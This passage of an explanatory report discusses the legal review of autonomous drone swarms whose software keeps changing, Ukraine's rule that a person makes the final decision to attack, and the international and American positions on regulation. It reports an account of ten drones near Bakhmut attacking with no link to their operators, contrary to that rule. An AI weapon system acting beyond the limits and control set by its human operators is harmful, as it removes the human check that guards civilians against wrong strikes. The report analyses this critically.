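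### Legal review when the software keeps changing

International law also requires many states to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result.

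The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires similar reviews. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding. The armed services must also arrange a review when they modify a weapon.

Lawyers must ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target. For a rifle, that depends mainly on the rifle and its ammunition, but for a swarm it also depends on the software and the surroundings. The same recognition software can be right almost every time where targets are common and usually wrong where they are rare, so a lawyer could reasonably approve a swarm for the wood and reject it for the wider district. Approval would mean very little unless it included such conditions and the commander saw them.

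No treaty sets a maximum share of wrong strikes, so lawyers have to decide whether a measured error rate is lawful. They depend on engineers to measure that rate, and the measurements may not cover every kind of place where the swarm will fly.

A swarm is harder to approve when its software keeps changing. Suppose a legal review takes three months and the developers release a new version every two weeks. About six versions will appear during the review, and the lawyers will approve a program the drones no longer run. If the drones learn from their own missions, different units might use different versions.

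Reviewing every change would overwhelm the lawyers, and most changes don't affect targeting. They could instead approve a range of permitted behaviour, such as certain classes of target, certain kinds of terrain and a maximum rate of false alarms on a fixed set of recordings. A new version that stayed within the range could enter service without another full review, but one that added a class of target would go back to the lawyers. This would let an army correct mistakes quickly, but an update could pass the test on those recordings and still fail on a type of harvester that nobody had filmed.

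An army could also stop the software from learning once the lawyers have approved it. The approval would then be easier to rely on, but known errors would stay in place until the next review.

A successful review doesn't make every later attack lawful. The commander still has to take feasible precautions each time, such as checking whether civilians have entered the area since the last reconnaissance flight.

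### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

In Ukraine, a person must make the final decision to attack. The researcher Gerald Mako describes the rule more strictly, as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack. Taken literally, his version would also forbid the automatic guidance that Ukraine's defence ministry tested in 2026. In practice, the rule seems to let software steer the drone to a target but not choose one.

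This rule could prevent more recognition errors than a review done years earlier because someone looks at the actual target, but only if that person has a clear picture and enough time.

The rule also works only if soldiers and manufacturers obey it. If Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Bakhmut is accurate, ten drones attacked without any link to their operators, even though the rule was supposed to prevent this. No public record shows that anyone in Ukraine investigated the test or punished those responsible.

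### The UN decision and the positions on regulation

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both can strongly influence the outcome because the UN weapons convention under which these talks began works by consensus.

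About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Others would ban only some of these weapons. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The safety argument for a ban holds only if neither testing nor limits on use can make wrong strikes rare enough. The argument is most convincing for weapons that attack people, since a camera may not show whether a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It is much weaker for a weapon that attacks warships in an area without civilian shipping. Many supporters of a ban also object to a machine deciding to kill anyone, however rarely it errs.

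For the remaining weapons, the Red Cross wants human supervision and binding limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The idea is that the software will keep making mistakes, but limits can contain the harm. For example, releasing single-use drones in small batches caps the number of wrong strikes, however faulty the software is. States have already accepted comparable technical limits for mines and cluster munitions. But foreign inspectors can count the submunitions in a bomb much more easily than they can check a time limit in a drone's software, and the drone's owner could change that limit after the inspection.

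The American government doesn't support a ban and prefers national rules and nonbinding commitments. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed its political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. A 2018 American paper argued that automated target selection can make attacks more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. The case for national rules assumes that each army can measure its weapons' errors and keep them acceptably low, and that it can be trusted to do so without outside enforcement.

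Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Armies have a strong reason to avoid weapons that might kill their own troops, but less reason to avoid ones that might hit a harvester in enemy territory, particularly if nobody will find out who hit it. Even Horowitz thinks Congress could help by writing the central role of human judgement into law.

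Supporters of faster fielding argue that rivals won't wait. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

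Under this position, an army could deploy a swarm without a firm limit on wrong strikes. It assumes that the army can correct mistakes in the field before they do too much harm, or that losing to a better-armed enemy would be worse than the wrong strikes. The first assumption is easier to test, but only if the army records what each drone hits. The second could be right in a war for national survival, but it is hard to test and could justify fielding almost any weapon.
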